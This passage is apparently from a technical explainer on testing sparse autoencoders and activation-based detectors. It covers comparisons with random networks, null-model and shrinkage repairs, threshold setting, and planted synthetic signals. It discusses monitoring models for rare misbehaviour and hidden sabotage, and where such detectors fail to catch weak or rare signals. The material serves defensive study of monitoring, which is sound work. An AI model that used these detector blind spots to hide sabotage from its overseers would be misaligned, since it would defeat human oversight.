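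For 100 latents from each SAE, a language model wrote an explanation of what activated the latent. It then judged whether the tokens marked in a set of texts fitted the explanation. The AUROC of these judgments measures how well the explanation predicts when the latent activates.

In Pythia-6.9B, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control was near chance. The gap was larger in the smallest models. Reconstruction quality was also often similar. The results held when Heap and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with ten times as much training data.

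A latent can be easy to explain because it responds to one word. In one random network, a latent fired on "trainers" and another on "papers". At every depth, latents in the random networks usually responded to one or a few different tokens. In the trained network, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, and some of these were still easy to explain. Heap and colleagues suggest that random networks give easily explained latents because the input text already consists of sparse features, which multiplication by a random matrix preserves, and because random layers may also make the activations sparser.

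The result is a problem for the scores more than for SAEs themselves, and Heap and colleagues say it does not show that SAEs learn nothing from training. It still matters to a developer looking for rare behaviour, because a latent that fires on 1 in 10,000 tokens and has a clear explanation may only be detecting a rare word.

Other tests separate trained and random networks better. An appendix to *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for SAEs, compares SAEs for Pythia-1B before and after training. The trained model's SAEs scored only slightly higher on explanations, but did much better when a classifier had to recognise a concept from a few latents. Heap and colleagues also cite studies in which SAEs found far more structure in a trained chess model than in a random one. In other work they cite, explanation scores separated trained single-layer transformers from random ones.

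Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, made the SAE random instead of the network. They fixed some of its directions at random values, or kept them close to their random starting points, and trained the rest on the activations of trained models. The main results were:

| Measure | Partly random SAEs | Ordinary SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
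| Quality of explanations | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Recognising concepts from a few latents | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Changing one fact without changing others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The version that stayed near its random starting point could still move its directions substantially towards real features. Each direction had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting value, which allows a cosine of about 0.6 with a real feature. A random direction in this model would typically have a cosine of about 0.02. The high scores therefore show that an SAE can score well even when its directions cannot fully align with real features, but they do not prove that learned directions are unnecessary.

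### Repairing the null model

The developer can estimate the null distribution from data instead of assuming it is Gaussian. One way is to rank scores against those of harmless inputs, but covering the far tail takes hundreds of thousands of harmless inputs. With fewer, the developer can estimate the centre and width of the noise from the middle half of the unlabelled scores, because 100 harmful inputs among a million hardly affect that half. This does not correct the shape of the tail, but in the Gaussian model it gives the width to within about 0.1%, which is enough to correct the 1% error that made higher criticism report a signal in pure noise.

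For methods that whiten the activations, a common repair is shrinkage, which mixes the estimated covariance matrix S with a simpler one:

(1 − s)S + s·t·I,

where t is the average variance and s lies between 0 and 1. In the earlier example with 16,384 trusted inputs, S underestimates the variance along one direction by a factor of four. Setting s to 0.5 reduces this error to a factor of 1.6. But shrinkage can also hide a real signal. If v lies in a direction with a true variance of 0.01, the same setting raises this to about 0.5, so the direction counts for only a fiftieth as much. The developer should therefore try several values of s and compare their detection rates at the same false-alarm rate.

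Whichever score the detector uses, the developer still has to set the threshold on held-out harmless traffic. All tokens from a text have to stay on the same side of the split, and the sample size is the number of texts. If 300,000 tokens from 3,000 texts raise no alarms, the developer can conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 1 text in 1,000 would raise one. If the developer treated the tokens as independent, they would instead conclude that fewer than about 1 token in 100,000 would raise one. Long and short texts may also need separate thresholds, since activations change with position.

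Testing a detector on a randomised network also shows how much of its performance comes from the text alone. In the *SAEBench* comparison, probes were right 94% of the time on the trained Pythia-1B and 84% on the untrained version. Only the last 10 points can come from what the network learned. A probe for hidden sabotage that did equally well on a random network would be detecting something about the wording of the prompt or the reply.

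### Planting signals of known strength

The developer can measure directly how weak a signal a detector can find by planting signals and counting how many the detector recovers. None of the repairs above does this.

Korznikov and colleagues did this for SAEs with synthetic activations. They created 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with rates from about 1 in 16 down to 1 in 300,000 and an average of 20 active at once. All four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the features and the fourth, a top-k SAE, recovered 43%. The recovered features were almost exclusively the most common ones. If recovery had strictly followed frequency, the top-k SAE would have recovered features down to a rate of about 1 in 1,100 and the others only down to about 1 in 35, so all four would have missed features with a rate of 1 in 10,000.

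A developer can run a similar test on real activations, which keeps their uneven variance, heavy tails and correlations:

1. Record one activation vector from each of a million texts that are very probably harmless.
2. Choose a direction v of length 1 and measure the standard deviation σ of the scores along it.
3. Pick 100 of the vectors at random and add μσv to each.
4. Run the whole detector, including whitening and the choice of threshold, and count how many of the 100 it flags.
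5. Repeat with other directions and shifts to find the smallest shift that the detector catches reliably.

With 100 planted signals, a measured detection rate near 50% has a standard error of 5 percentage points, and ten repetitions reduce this to about 1.6 points. The planted signals should lie along the directions of known features as well as random directions, because real features may lie in directions with unusually low or high noise.

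Even so, the test is easier than detecting real misbehaviour, because every planted signal has the same direction and strength. Real sabotage may take several forms and affect other features as well. A more realistic test would use a model trained to misbehave on a known fraction of inputs, though misbehaviour that researchers train into a model may still differ from misbehaviour that arises by itself.
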